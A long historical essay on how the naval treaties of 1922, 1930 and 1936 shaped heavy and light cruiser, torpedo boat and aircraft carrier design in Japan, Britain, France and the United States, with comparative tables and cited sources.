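| *Furutaka* (Japan) | 1926 | 7,100 declared, 8,100 actual | 6 of 7.9-inch | 76 mm | 34.5 |
| *Duquesne* (France) | 1927 | 10,000 | 8 of 8-inch | None | 33.7 |
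| Kent (Britain) | 1928 | 9,750–9,870 | 8 of 8-inch | 25 mm | 31.5 |
| *Trento* (Italy) | 1929 | 10,000 declared, somewhat more in fact | 8 of 8-inch | 70 mm | 35 |
| *Pensacola* (US) | 1930 | About 9,100 actual | 10 of 8-inch | 102 mm | 32.5 |
| *New Orleans* (US) | 1934 | 10,000 | 9 of 8-inch | 127 mm | 32.7 |
| *Algérie* (France) | 1934 | 10,000 | 8 of 8-inch | 110 mm | 31 |

The belt column leaves out other armour. The Kents had up to 111 mm around their magazines, and the *Duquesne* had 30 mm boxes around its magazines and steering gear.

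Most early designers chose speed over protection. One reason, given in a June 1927 newspaper article in Papers Past, was that a fast ship on a zigzag course was harder to hit with a torpedo. France had a different reason for making the *Duquesne* fast and lightly armoured, which was reasonable for a ship intended for long-range scouting and for work on the trade routes, where it would outgun light cruisers and armed merchant ships and outrun anything stronger.

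The treaty limit was not the only reason for thin armour. France's earlier Duguay-Trouin class displaced only 7,250 tons and had almost no armour either. The treaty would have allowed nearly 3,000 tons more protection, but France would have had to pay for a larger ship.

By 1931 the early treaty cruisers had critics on both sides of the Atlantic. Sir William Berry, a former chief naval designer for Britain, wrote that one well-placed salvo of 8-inch shells would put a 10,000-ton cruiser out of action, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. The report also argued that protection had been sacrificed to speed and that any further ships should be slower. A 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article agreed that these ships could not survive long against each other, but it called for more speed and criticized designers for giving it up in favor of guns and endurance under fire. With the weight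 fixed, addressing either complaint would have made the other worse.

### The *Pensacola*'s unused weight

American designers had less experience in saving weight than this work required. The US Navy had put little effort into it before 1922, according to Sims and colleagues. According to History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*, the General Board considered ships of 5,000 to 10,000 tons with 5-, 6- or 8-inch guns before choosing a 10,000-ton ship with ten 8-inch guns.

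The designers then overestimated what the ship would weigh. They expected the *Pensacola*'s sister ship, the *Salt Lake City*, to displace 11,568 tons fully loaded, but it displaced 10,666, about 900 tons less than expected. The same error left the *Northampton* about 600 tons under its expected weight, because builders had started work on that class before anyone knew the full extent of the error.

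Some margin was sensible, because a ship that came out too heavy would break the treaty and the navy could not easily remove the excess. But 900 tons was more than twice the weight of all the armour on the *Duquesne*, and the navy could not save the unused tonnage for another ship. There was no limit on total cruiser tonnage before 1930, and the limit set then allowed eighteen heavy cruisers at exactly 10,000 tons each, so making one ship lighter did not make room for a nineteenth.

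The two classes of light ships, which sailors called "tinclads", also had problems at sea. They were too stable, which made them roll deeply and snap back upright. In early 1931 this motion broke the *Salt Lake City*'s topmast, which carried the aerial for long-range radio. Firing all three guns of a turret together seriously damaged the hull, and the sterns shook at high speed until the navy stiffened them.

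Once the navy understood the error, it put more armour on ships already under construction. It then designed the much better protected New Orleans class and tried to switch five cruisers on order to the new plans. It switched the three in its own yards, but changing the private builders' contracts for the *Portland* and the *Indianapolis* would have cost too much. The *Indianapolis* was nearly 1,200 tons over its planned full load, so American weight estimates were still unreliable.

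The New Orleans class was meant to displace 11,585 tons fully loaded, only 17 tons more than planned for the *Salt Lake City*, and was slightly faster. It carried one gun fewer and no torpedo tubes. War games had suggested that American cruisers would seldom use torpedoes, though British and Japanese cruisers later used them to good effect.

Utah Digital Newspapers' *Show new cruisers well protected* reports that weight savings had allowed the heaviest deck armour yet fitted to a cruiser of this type. One group in the navy wanted still more armour on the last three ships, even if that made them slower, but the high command preferred to keep the speed.

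### How fast protection improved

France laid down the *Duquesne* in October 1924 and the *Algérie* in March 1931. Between the two ships, armour rose from about 4 per cent of standard displacement to about 26 per cent. Designers gave up speed for part of this increase, since the *Algérie* was 2.7 knots slower. The Suffren class, which France built between the two, is a fairer comparison and shows that designers also got more out of the same weight. The *Algérie* had over 1,000 tons more armour than its predecessors and less engine power than the Suffrens, but it was just as fast because its hull had a better shape.

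Much of the American improvement, by contrast, came from using weight that the first designs had wasted, which a navy can do only once. Britain put its next small gain into speed. The Naval Historical Society of Australia says that the London class, which followed the Kents, had a new hull form meant to make it slightly faster, with minor changes to the armour. The Kents got more armour only in refits between 1935 and 1938, according to *Allied Warships*.

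Designers judged armour not by thickness alone but by its immune zone, the band of ranges at which a given shell could penetrate neither the belt nor the deck. At short range, a shell hits the side fast enough to go through the belt, and at very long range it falls steeply and can go through the deck. For example, a ship might be safe from 8-inch shells between 15,000 and 22,000 yards. A thicker belt adds weight but little benefit if it still cannot stop the shell at any range where the ship is likely to fight.

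Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who headed the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, said that adding to the early cruisers' side armour "doesn't purchase you very much in protection against an 8 in. gun", as quoted by StMU Research Scholars, a student history site. The *Furutaka*'s armour was meant to stop 6-inch shells at 12,000 to 15,000 metres. According to Navypedia, the *Algérie* had an immune zone of 18,000 to 26,000 metres, apparently against the 8-inch guns of Germany's later Hipper class. Protection from another heavy cruiser's guns at some ranges was a bigger advance than the extra 34 mm of belt armour suggests.

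The two lawful designs of 1934 were much more alike than those of the 1920s, though two ships are a small sample. They differed by one gun, 1.7 knots and 17 mm of belt, while the earlier 10,000-ton ships ranged from no belt to 102 mm and from 31.5 to 35 knots. Japan's Myōkō class and Italy's Zara class also had better protection, but both exceeded the tonnage limit. France designed the *Algérie* as an opponent for the Zaras, so its designers were trying to match a heavier ship without breaking the treaty.

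### The surprise of 1926

Designers could copy or answer a foreign ship only if they knew what was in it. The 1922 treaty did not require navies to tell each other the size of new cruisers, and in April 1926 the *Furutaka* surprised British observers. The naval correspondent of London's *Daily News* wrote that Japan had secretly built four cruisers, and that even Japanese officers in Britain had not known. Papers Past's *Naval Surprise* and Otago Daily Times' *Japanese Cruisers* (1926) carried the story in New Zealand, but both printed the same cable.

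The ships were hardly secret, since the newspaper report of May 1924 on Japan's building programme had already listed four cruisers of 7,500 tons. But the correspondent was surprised by how much Japan had fitted into them. The *Furutaka*, declared at 7,100 tons, carried six heavy guns in single turrets, three forward and three aft. He thought this arrangement made it less likely that a few lucky hits would silence all the guns, and that single guns could fire faster than pairs. He concluded that the ships were better value than the larger and more expensive cruisers Britain was building.

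Hiraga had designed the ship with this kind of comparison in mind. He wanted heavier guns than Britain's Hawkins class, better protection than British and American cruisers, and a speed of at least 35 knots, all on the smallest possible displacement. The finished ship was still well below the treaty maximum, but it was about 1,000 tons heavier than planned, which reduced its speed by half a knot. The turrets had only 25 mm of armour, and in the late 1930s Japan replaced the six single mounts with three twin turrets. Anyone who planned a reply from the figures published in 1926 would have been trying to match a better ship than the one Japan had built.

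## How the 1930 treaty moved the race to light cruisers and small ships

The London treaty of 1930 closed a gap in the cruiser limits for the United States, Britain and Japan by setting separate totals for heavy and light cruisers. Eighteen months later, Japan laid down a light cruiser designed for fifteen 6.1-inch (155 mm) guns, the largest calibre the treaty allowed on light cruisers.

### The heavy cruiser quotas

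The treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan's quota covered only the ships it already had or was building. Japan's limit of 108,400 tons equals four ships at the *Furutaka*'s declared 7,100 tons plus eight of 10,000. *The Naval Treaty*, a British Official Wireless news report of 30 April 1930, says the navy minister, A. V. Alexander, told Parliament that Britain would give up three 10,000-ton cruisers, two from its 1928 programme and one from the next. The United States gave up five of the 23 heavy cruisers it had been planning when it came to London.

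Navies could not make room for more heavy cruisers by scrapping old light ones. In letters of May and June 1930, which NavWeaps reproduces with the treaty, the three governments agreed that a navy could replace an over-age cruiser only with one from the same group, heavy or light. A cruiser laid down after 1919 became over-age 20 years after its completion. Navies could shift tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the receiving category's total, but not into heavy cruisers.

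Article 16 set the tonnage each navy could have in service at the end of 1936:

| Category | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
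| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent in heavy cruisers too. The United States objected strongly and the Japanese government gave way, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Admiral Katō Hiroharu, the chief of the naval staff, then tried to get the emperor to block the treaty, which helped start a political crisis in Japan.

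Article 18 softened the 60 per cent ratio by delaying the last three American ships. The United States planned to complete fifteen heavy cruisers, or 150,000 tons, by 1935. It could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. If Japan had its full 108,400 tons throughout, its share would fall in steps:

| Year | Most heavy cruisers the US could have completed | Tonnage | Japan's share |
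|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 150,000 | 72.3% |
| 1936 | 16 | 160,000 | 67.8% |
| 1937 | 17 | 170,000 | 63.8% |
| 1938 | 18 | 180,000 | 60.2% |

The treaty expired at the end of 1936, before the 60 per cent ratio could take full effect. Japanese officers still had reason to worry, because the Americans could start the last ships before the treaty expired. Having accepted the ratio once, Japan would also find it harder to refuse at the next conference, although Article 23 provided that the 1930 terms would not prejudice any party's position there.

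The United States could also give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. This figure came from the bargain with Britain. If the Americans had exchanged all three, they would have had 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, for a total of 338,998 tons, almost exactly Britain's 339,000. The two governments were thus treating one ton of heavy cruiser as worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser. Admiral Jones's estimate that a 6-inch gun was worth 0.96 of an 8-inch one suggests that this ratio overvalued the heavy cruiser.

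### Japan's fifteen-gun light cruiser

A light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons, so a navy that had used up its heavy cruiser quota could build another ship of nearly the same size and arm it with more guns of a smaller calibre.

The limit on total tonnage pushed Japan toward smaller ships, at least on paper, when it planned the Mogami class. According to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, Japan could lawfully build 50,955 tons of new light cruisers by the end of 1936. The naval staff decided to use this for four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, a total of 50,900 tons. At the 10,000-ton maximum, Japan could have built only five.

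The naval staff was less willing to reduce what each ship could do. Its designers started from plans for an improved version of the Takao class, Japan's last heavy cruisers under the quota. They had to fit fifteen 155 mm guns in five triple turrets, twelve torpedo tubes and engines for 37 knots. The armour had to protect the magazines from 8-inch shells and the machinery from 6.1-inch shells. These requirements were in some ways stricter than those for the 10,000-ton ships.

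The *Mogami*'s declared displacement of 8,500 tons was unrealistic. Its engines produced 152,000 horsepower and would have weighed about 3,100 tons at the British weight per horsepower used earlier for the French cruisers. That would have left 5,400 tons for everything else, including armour. The *Algérie*'s hull, armament, equipment and stores weighed about 5,700 tons without armour. Japanese engines may have been lighter than British ones, and the builders welded much of the hull to save weight. Even so, the design had reached 9,500 tons by 1931, and the finished ships were heavier still.

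The 155 mm gun was a good substitute for an 8-inch one. According to NavWeaps, it fired a 123-pound shell about five times a minute, so fifteen guns could fire some 9,200 pounds of shells a minute. Ten 8-inch guns with 250-pound shells would each have needed to fire nearly four times a minute to match this. The 155 mm gun was also accurate. In August 1938 the *Mikuma*, the *Mogami*'s sister ship, fired several salvos at about 20,000 metres with an average spread of only 278 metres, much less than Japan's 8-inch cruisers achieved. The larger gun's main advantage was that its shells could pierce thicker armour.

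The designers also wanted to use the guns against aircraft and planned for the barrels to rise to 75 degrees. They settled for 55 degrees after finding that the guns would fire too slowly at high angles and that the mountings were too delicate. During the first ship's trials, turrets three and four jammed under strain because the builders had joined their supports to the superstructure. A better way of fixing the supports to the hull solved this.

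### The American and British replies

The United States answered with the Brooklyn class, whose ships also carried fifteen guns, each of 6-inch caliber, and displaced nearly 10,000 tons. The navy's ten older Omaha-class cruisers took up 70,500 tons of the American light cruiser allowance. The remaining 73,000 tons left room for seven ships of the largest size allowed, and the navy initially ordered seven Brooklyns.

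The *Mogami* was only part of the reason for such large ships. Conrad Waters writes in *British Fiji Class Cruisers and their Derivatives* that the Japanese and American navies both still preferred large cruisers for the Pacific. The Americans had argued for them at Geneva in 1927, mainly because they wanted long range. They would probably have built large light cruisers whatever Japan did, but the *Mogami* gave them a strong reason to fit as many guns as possible.

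Britain had hoped the other navies would build small ships, and before the London conference it ordered the cruiser *Leander*, with eight 6-inch guns, partly to persuade them. It also agreed to plan for fifty cruisers instead of seventy. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wanted an agreement with the United States, and the Admiralty accepted the lower number only for the life of the treaty. The negotiators based the British tonnage figures on a new light cruiser of about 6,500 tons. Besides the cruisers already under construction, Article 20 let Britain complete 91,000 tons of replacements by the end of 1936, enough for exactly fourteen ships of that size.

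The fifteen-gun ships badly outclassed the *Leander*. In the summer of 1933 the Admiralty began designing the Town class, which carried twelve 6-inch guns and displaced just over 9,000 tons. The 91,000-ton allowance would cover fourteen ships of 6,500 tons but only ten of 9,100. Britain had already used part of the allowance on smaller cruisers, so the actual loss was smaller, but Waters confirms that the larger design left too little tonnage for a fleet of fifty. The new ships also cost nearly as much as the County class, the 8-inch cruisers that Britain had found too expensive to build in large numbers.

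The 6.1-inch dividing line between light and heavy cruisers had therefore failed to give Britain the cheap cruiser it wanted. The other navies could still build ships of the old maximum size with smaller guns, and once they did, a British cruiser of 6,500 tons was no longer a safe choice. Britain had faced the same problem in the 1920s.

After 1930, each of the three navies also had a total limit. According to Seaforth Publishing's summary of *Warships After London* (2020), John Jordan's history of warship design from 1930 to 1936, the new total limits often led to smaller designs and made navies balance the size of each ship against the number of ships. The large light cruisers were an exception, but the limits still applied to them, leaving room for seven American ships and six Japanese ones.

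### How the *Mogami* became a heavy cruiser

In 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired, Japan replaced the triple 155 mm turrets on all four Mogami-class cruisers with twin 8-inch turrets, five to a ship. The two Tone-class cruisers, the other ships in its six-ship plan, had also been designed for 155 mm guns, but Japan changed the design during construction and completed them with 8-inch guns. The six ships raised Japan's total from 12 heavy cruisers to 18, the same number the treaty had allowed the United States.

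Japan also reused the old turrets. It put some on its largest battleships, the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, and on the light cruiser *Ōyodo*, and used others in coastal defences.

Whether the *Mogami* was ever really meant to be a light cruiser depends partly on when Japan planned the swap. Navypedia says the naval staff asked from the start for turrets that shipyards could quickly replace with twin 8-inch ones, but it does not cite a document. NavWeaps describes the ship's triple mounting as generally resembling the twin 8-inch mounting adapted for three guns, which fits this account. But engineers often adapt an existing mounting to save time, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a plan.

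A US technical mission to Japan reported after the war that Japan had made no armour-piercing shells for the 155 mm gun since about 1935, the year the *Mogami* entered service. Stopping production that early would make sense if the navy expected to replace the guns soon. However, the mission said production stopped because converting the cruisers had left large stocks of shells. The conversion came four years later, so the reported date may be wrong.

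Japan was also slow to use the option. The treaty expired in December 1936, but work on the new guns did not begin until January 1939. Two of the ships spent much of that time in the yards for hull repairs, which explains some of the delay. The navy probably designed the ships so that it could change the guns, but the evidence does not show that it had already decided when to do so.

Designing a light cruiser so that it could later take 8-inch turrets broke no rule in the 1930 treaty, which limited the guns a cruiser carried but not the guns it could be refitted to carry. The effectiveness of the heavy cruiser quota therefore depended on how long a shipyard would need to change the turrets. A smaller hull could not have carried five 8-inch turrets, so a lower size limit on light cruisers would have made this option much less useful.

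### Torpedo boats under 600 tons

Article 8 of the treaty also exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less from the limits on total tonnage, whatever their speed, guns or torpedoes. It exempted ships of 600 to 2,000 tons only if they had no torpedoes, were no faster than 20 knots, had no gun above 6.1 inches and carried at most four guns above 3 inches. This second exemption suited slow escorts and patrol ships. A navy that wanted a fast, torpedo-armed ship that did not count against its destroyer allowance had to keep it to 600 tons or less.

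Japan's four Chidori-class torpedo boats each carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes on a design displacement of just over 500 tons. Its large Fubuki-class destroyers carried six 5-inch guns on about 1,700 tons, so the torpedo boats had half the guns on roughly a third of the displacement.

Heavy guns on a small ship are dangerous because they sit high above the water. When a ship leans over, the water pushes it back upright with a turning force, called the righting moment. For small angles this is

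displacement × GM × sin(angle of lean).

GM is the distance from the ship's centre of gravity up to the metacentre, a point whose height depends on the shape of the underwater hull. Putting weight high in the ship raises the centre of gravity and reduces GM. If GM falls to zero, the ship no longer rights itself.

Adding 30 tons of guns four metres above the centre of gravity of a 600-ton boat would raise that centre by 30 × 4 ÷ 630, or about 19 centimetres. On a 10,000-ton cruiser, the same guns would raise it by just over one centimetre. A torpedo boat's metacentric height (GM) may be well under a metre, so a few such additions can use up most of its margin of safety.

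The *Tomozuru*, one of the four boats, capsized in rough seas off the naval base at Sasebo on 12 March 1934, less than three weeks after its completion. About 100 of its crew died. The navy then refitted the class with lighter guns and fewer torpedo tubes, and checked the stability of its other ships.

The checks led to changes in the Mogami class too. According to Navypedia, the navy lowered the superstructure on all four ships and left out the planned aircraft hangar. On *Suzuya* and *Kumano*, which were less far along, it also reduced the height between decks and cut the boilers from ten to eight.

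### The typhoon of 1935

A stable ship can still have a hull too weak for the sea. During trials, the *Mogami*'s hull bent out of shape in even slightly rough water. The navy repaired the ship and put it into service in July 1935. On 26 September, the *Mogami* and the *Mikuma* were with the Fourth Fleet, which had been assembled for the annual manoeuvres, when it met a typhoon east of Japan. Both cruisers suffered serious hull damage. The waves tore the bows off two destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and the *Yūgiri*, and damaged many other ships.

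The navy stopped work on the *Suzuya* and the *Kumano* and finished a stronger design in the summer of 1936. Workers replaced most of the welds in heavily loaded parts of the hull with rivets, strengthened the ship's lengthwise structure, and added large bulges to the sides for stability. The greater width and weight cut the top speed from 37 to 35 knots. Work on the first two ships went on until late 1937 and early 1938, so Japan had little use of its new cruisers for over two years after the typhoon.

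The 1930 treaty may not be to blame for all of this. Its influence is clearest in the torpedo boats, because the 600-ton limit gave Japan a direct reason to keep them small. Japan's limit on total light cruiser tonnage also encouraged it to attempt six cruisers when it had room for only five full-size ones.

The two destroyers do not fit this explanation. Both belonged to the Fubuki class, which Japan designed in the 1920s, when no treaty limited the number of destroyers or their total tonnage. Japan's naval staff was already asking for more weapons than its designers could safely fit. Britain and the United States worked under the same kind of limits after 1930 and had no comparable disaster. The treaty made overloading more tempting, but the Japanese navy chose how much risk to take. After paying to build the overloaded ships, it had to pay again to make them safe.

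### The 8,000-ton limit of 1936

By 1934 the Admiralty was preparing for another conference and wanted to correct the weakness of the London terms. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the navy's professional head, approved a memorandum that restored the goal of seventy cruisers, ten of which could be over-age. Britain also had to replace its old battleships, so it needed cheaper cruisers. The memorandum therefore proposed an end to new heavy cruisers and a lower size limit for light ones.

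The Americans had rejected similar ideas in 1927. According to Waters, they were more willing to accept them this time because they had ordered enough large cruisers for their immediate needs. The State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935* records that the conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan withdrew in January, and the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without it in March 1936.

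Article 6, in the text on NavWeaps, barred the three countries from starting any heavy cruiser, or any light cruiser above 8,000 tons, before 1 January 1943. Article 4 barred new capital ships of less than 17,500 tons, or with main guns smaller than 10 inches, until the same date. Together, the two articles banned new cruisers and battleships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, so none of them could get around the ban on heavy cruisers by building a slightly larger ship and calling it a small battleship.

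The 1930 treaty exempted fast torpedo boats of 600 tons or less from its limits. The new treaty counted any surface warship above 100 tons that carried torpedoes as a light surface vessel, and a navy had to announce each one at least four months before laying the keel. But the total limits were gone, so a navy could build as many as it liked once it had announced them.

The 8,000-ton limit had a wide exception. A country could build light or heavy cruisers of up to 10,000 tons if it decided that its security was materially affected by another power's cruiser construction, whether or not that power was a party to the treaty. It had to notify the other parties and explain why, and they could then build such cruisers too. Japan was outside the treaty and already had large cruisers in service or under construction, so any of the three parties could have made a plausible case for using the exception.

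Britain built its Fiji class to the new limit, with twelve 6-inch guns, the same number as the Towns, on about 1,000 tons less. Waters describes the ships as very cramped and says they had trouble taking the extra electronics, light anti-aircraft guns and crew they needed during the war. To make room, Britain cut the main turrets from four to three in later versions.

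## Aircraft carriers and the weapons the treaties left uncapped

When the delegates at Washington capped aircraft carriers in 1922, nobody knew how useful they would be. The United States commissioned its first carrier, the converted coal ship *Langley*, that year. Japan's first, the *Hōshō*, was still under construction, and only Britain had several. The delegates set no limits on aircraft or torpedoes, which by 1941 could sink any ship the treaties had capped.

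### The carrier rules of 1922

The Washington treaty limited total carrier tonnage to 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, and it limited each carrier to 27,000 tons, with one exception. Article IX (treaty text in Harding and Hughes) allowed each navy two carriers of up to 33,000 tons if it stayed within its total. To save money, a navy could convert these from capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap. Article XIII forbade turning any other ship marked for scrapping back into a warship.

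*Sizing the Carriers* (Tangredi, 2021) traces the exception to the American delegation. The US Navy had already chosen two unfinished battle cruisers for conversion and expected them to displace about 33,000 tons, so the conference adopted that figure. The delegates had also set the 10,000-ton cruiser limit to fit ships that one navy wanted to keep.

A carrier could have no more than ten guns above 6 inches, or eight if it exceeded 27,000 tons. It also had to be designed exclusively for carrying aircraft. Without these rules, a navy could have built a huge cruiser, added a small flight deck and called it a carrier.

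Navies normally could not replace a carrier until it was twenty years old, but Article VIII classed every carrier that existed or was under construction on 12 November 1921 as experimental, so its owner could replace it at any age. Article VIII required replacements to stay within the tonnage totals and exempted no ships from them, although Tangredi writes that experimental status kept the *Langley* and the *Hōshō* out of the totals. The *Hōshō* did not count toward the totals because the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, and the *Hōshō* was smaller.

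### From battle cruisers to carriers

The United States laid down six Lexington-class battle cruisers in 1920 and 1921. The navy began to consider converting some of them into carriers early in 1921, months before the conference, according to History of War's *Lexington class battlecruisers*. After the treaty it converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* and gave up the other four. The two carriers entered service in late 1927 and cost about $45 million each. They kept their 180,000-horsepower engines and could exceed 33 knots.

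The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* each displaced about 36,000 tons, 3,000 more than the limit. The Americans justified this with a rule on reconstruction, which let a navy add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship or carrier for defence against air and submarine attack. They counted the ships' conversion to carriers as reconstruction, declared each ship at 33,000 tons and left the extra protection out of the figure. This stretched the wording, because the rule covered "retained" ships and "existing tonnage", while these two were unfinished hulls that the treaty otherwise required the Americans to scrap.

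Japan planned to convert two battle cruisers, the *Amagi* and the *Akagi*, into carriers. An earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* in September 1923, so the navy used the *Kaga*, a condemned battleship, instead. Article IX allowed the conversion of any two condemned ships, so Japan needed no new agreement. The *Kaga* was about five knots slower than the *Akagi*. Japan declared both at 26,900 tons, which used 53,800 tons of its 81,000-ton carrier limit.

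Both Japanese ships began with three flight decks, one above another at the bow, so that aircraft could take off from several levels. This suited the light aircraft of the 1920s. As aircraft grew heavier and needed longer takeoff runs, the navy rebuilt each ship in the 1930s with a single full-length deck, which its large hull made possible.

Given the choice, American officers would probably have started with smaller carriers. According to Tangredi, even the navy's strongest supporters of aviation believed in the early 1920s that many small carriers would be more useful than a few big ones. The two conversions gave them large carriers to experiment with anyway. U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Aspects Carrier and Cruiser Design* (1930) reports that the *Lexington* once covered 770 nautical miles in a day, an average of 32 knots. In 1929 the *Saratoga* made a simulated surprise attack on the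 Panama Canal, and in 1932 both ships made one on Pearl Harbor.

### Dividing the remaining tonnage

At 33,000 tons each, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* left the United States 69,000 tons for other carriers. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, proposed five carriers of 13,800 tons each. Tangredi describes this as the smallest size that allowed an acceptable flight deck, but it was also exactly one-fifth of the remaining tonnage. If the Americans had counted the two big ships at 36,000 tons each, the remaining 63,000 tons would have been enough for only four carriers of that size.

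In February 1923 designers also drew a carrier of 29,250 tons with nine 8-inch guns, according to Shipscribe, and in April they drew one of 13,000 tons, but the navy built neither. The larger design would have broken the 27,000-ton limit unless its displacement included fuel, since the two conversions had used up the exception.

Moffett got one of his small carriers. The *Ranger*, laid down in 1931 and commissioned in 1934, displaced about 14,600 tons. It cost roughly half as much as the *Lexington* or the *Saratoga*, though their prices included a 90 per cent overrun. The navy saved weight by leaving out underwater protection and accepting a speed of about 29 knots. At first the ship could not carry torpedo bombers.

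The table compares the *Ranger* with other carriers. Navies counted aircraft in different ways, and later aircraft were larger, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Carrier | Entered service | Standard tons | Speed in knots | Aircraft | Tons per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* (US) | 1927 | 36,000 | 33 | 78 | 460 |
| *Ryūjō* (Japan) | 1933 | 7,900 | 29 | 48 | 165 |
| *Ranger* (US) | 1934 | 14,600 | 29 | 76 | 190 |
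| *Yorktown* (US) | 1937 | 19,800 | 32.5 | 90 | 220 |
| *Ark Royal* (Britain) | 1938 | 22,000 | 31 | 72 | 305 |
| *Hiryū* (Japan) | 1939 | 17,300 | 34 | 64 | 270 |
| *Shōkaku* (Japan) | 1941 | 25,700 | 34 | 72 | 355 |

Small carriers made good use of scarce tonnage if a navy cared only about the number of aircraft. American studies estimated that another 4,000 tons would let a carrier operate fifteen more aircraft, or one for every 267 tons, while the *Ranger* had one for every 190 tons. Each extra aircraft on a larger ship therefore took more tonnage than one on the *Ranger*, although Tangredi takes the studies as evidence that size was cheap.

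Larger carriers were better in other ways. In a 1931 letter, Moffett himself argued that more displacement allowed higher speed, armour for the machinery and magazines, and a hull divided into more watertight compartments. A large ship could also operate new aircraft as they grew bigger. The *Ranger* could not keep up with this growth, and during the Second World War the navy thought it too vulnerable for the Pacific and kept it in the Atlantic.

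The next two carriers, the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*, displaced about 20,000 tons each. After them and the *Ranger*, the United States had about 14,500 tons left, which it used for the *Wasp*, another small carrier. Tangredi attributes the *Wasp*'s small size to its approval in 1934, before the *Ranger* had proved inadequate. But Moffett had made the case for larger ships three years earlier, so the limited tonnage left is probably the better explanation.

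A ship's tonnage did not fix how many aircraft it carried, either. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who commanded the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons, gradually increased the *Saratoga*'s aircraft from 74 to 90 and the *Langley*'s from 24 to 48. The United States gained forty aircraft at sea, more than half of what the *Ranger* carried, without building a ship.

### The *Ryūjō* and the 10,000-ton threshold

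Japan had less carrier tonnage left, and in November 1929 it laid down the *Ryūjō*, with a planned displacement of about 7,900 tons. Like the *Hōshō*, it fell below the 10,000-ton threshold, so the treaty did not count it, and Japan could have built as many ships of this size as it could afford.

The 1930 treaty closed the gap while the *Ryūjō* was still on the slipway. Article 3, as NavWeaps reproduces it, redefined a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Japan now had to count both the *Ryūjō* and the *Hōshō* toward its carrier limit, which left less than 12,000 tons for new carriers.

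The navy had designed the *Ryūjō* as a very light ship, with little protection, to stay under a threshold that no longer mattered. During construction it added a second hangar on top of the first, which doubled the number of aircraft from 24 to 48 but made the ship top-heavy. After the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in 1934, workers removed four of the *Ryūjō*'s twelve 5-inch guns and added ballast and larger bulges. After the typhoon of 1935 damaged the ship, the navy raised its low bow by one deck. By 1936 the ship displaced 10,400 tons, so it would have counted as a carrier even under the old definition.

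### A cruiser with a flight deck

Another gap in the same article of the 1930 treaty allowed a capital ship, cruiser or destroyer to have a landing deck without counting as a carrier, as long as carrying aircraft was not its only purpose. The treaty excluded existing capital ships, so cruisers were the practical choice.

According to U.S. Naval Institute (1941), American representatives had proposed the provision because the United States was short of carrier tonnage. The article gives 80,000 tons as the quarter of the 6-inch cruiser allowance that could have landing decks, but that is a quarter of the whole American cruiser allowance, heavy and light together. The navy could have built seven flying-deck cruisers with the 73,000 tons it later used for the Brooklyn-class light cruisers.

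Moffett had wanted eight such ships before the treaty, with guns forward and a flight deck aft, because they would not use up carrier tonnage. The General Board turned him down in 1925 but reconsidered after the London conference left the carrier limit at 135,000 tons. Admiral William Pratt also supported the idea, though he saw the ship mainly as a cruiser. According to a U.S. Senate document, both he and Moffett had advised the American delegation in London.

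The 1930 U.S. Naval Institute article makes the case for it. A fast carrier was too valuable to send ahead with the scouting cruisers, where an early surprise might sink it. Smaller ships with flight decks could go instead. They could also protect trade, because their bombers could support weaker cruisers as old battleships had done in 1914. The writer thought such a ship would have changed the battle of Coronel, where a German squadron destroyed two British cruisers. He conceded it would need light escorts, partly to help its aircraft find their way back.

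Admiral Hilary Jones, the American delegate at Geneva in 1927, disagreed. In 1933 he called the ship "a hermaphrodite – neither a real cruiser nor a real airplane carrier", according to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. Admiral Reeves opposed it too. The tight weight budget of a treaty cruiser supports their view, since a hangar and flight deck would have taken scarce space and weight from guns and armour.

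The Secretary of the Navy asked Congress for $20 million in the 1932 budget to build an experimental flying-deck cruiser, but the Depression had begun and Congress refused. The navy was still designing these ships in January 1940, when a 12,200-ton version had room for 36 aircraft, but it never built one.

### Tenders and liners built for conversion

A navy could also keep ships that could quickly be converted into carriers. The 1930 treaty exempted tenders, which supply and repair other vessels, under certain conditions. A tender could not exceed 20 knots, carry armour or torpedo tubes, have aircraft land on it, or operate more than three aircraft. These conditions applied to the ship as built, and a navy could still choose a hull that would suit a flight deck later.

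Japan built several such ships. The submarine tender *Taigei*, completed in March 1934, became the carrier *Ryūhō* in November 1942, with room for at least 31 aircraft. It needed new engines to reach 26.5 knots, and the conversion took nearly a year, partly because an American bomb hit the ship in the yard in April 1942. Two other submarine tenders and two seaplane tenders became carriers between 1940 and 1944.

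Article XIV of the 1922 treaty set a stricter rule for liners, banning peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except for stiffening decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. In 1939, after the treaty had expired, Japan laid down two large liners with naval subsidies and plans for conversion. They became the carriers *Hiyō* and *Junyō* in 1942. Their top speed was about 25 knots, much slower than the best fleet carriers.

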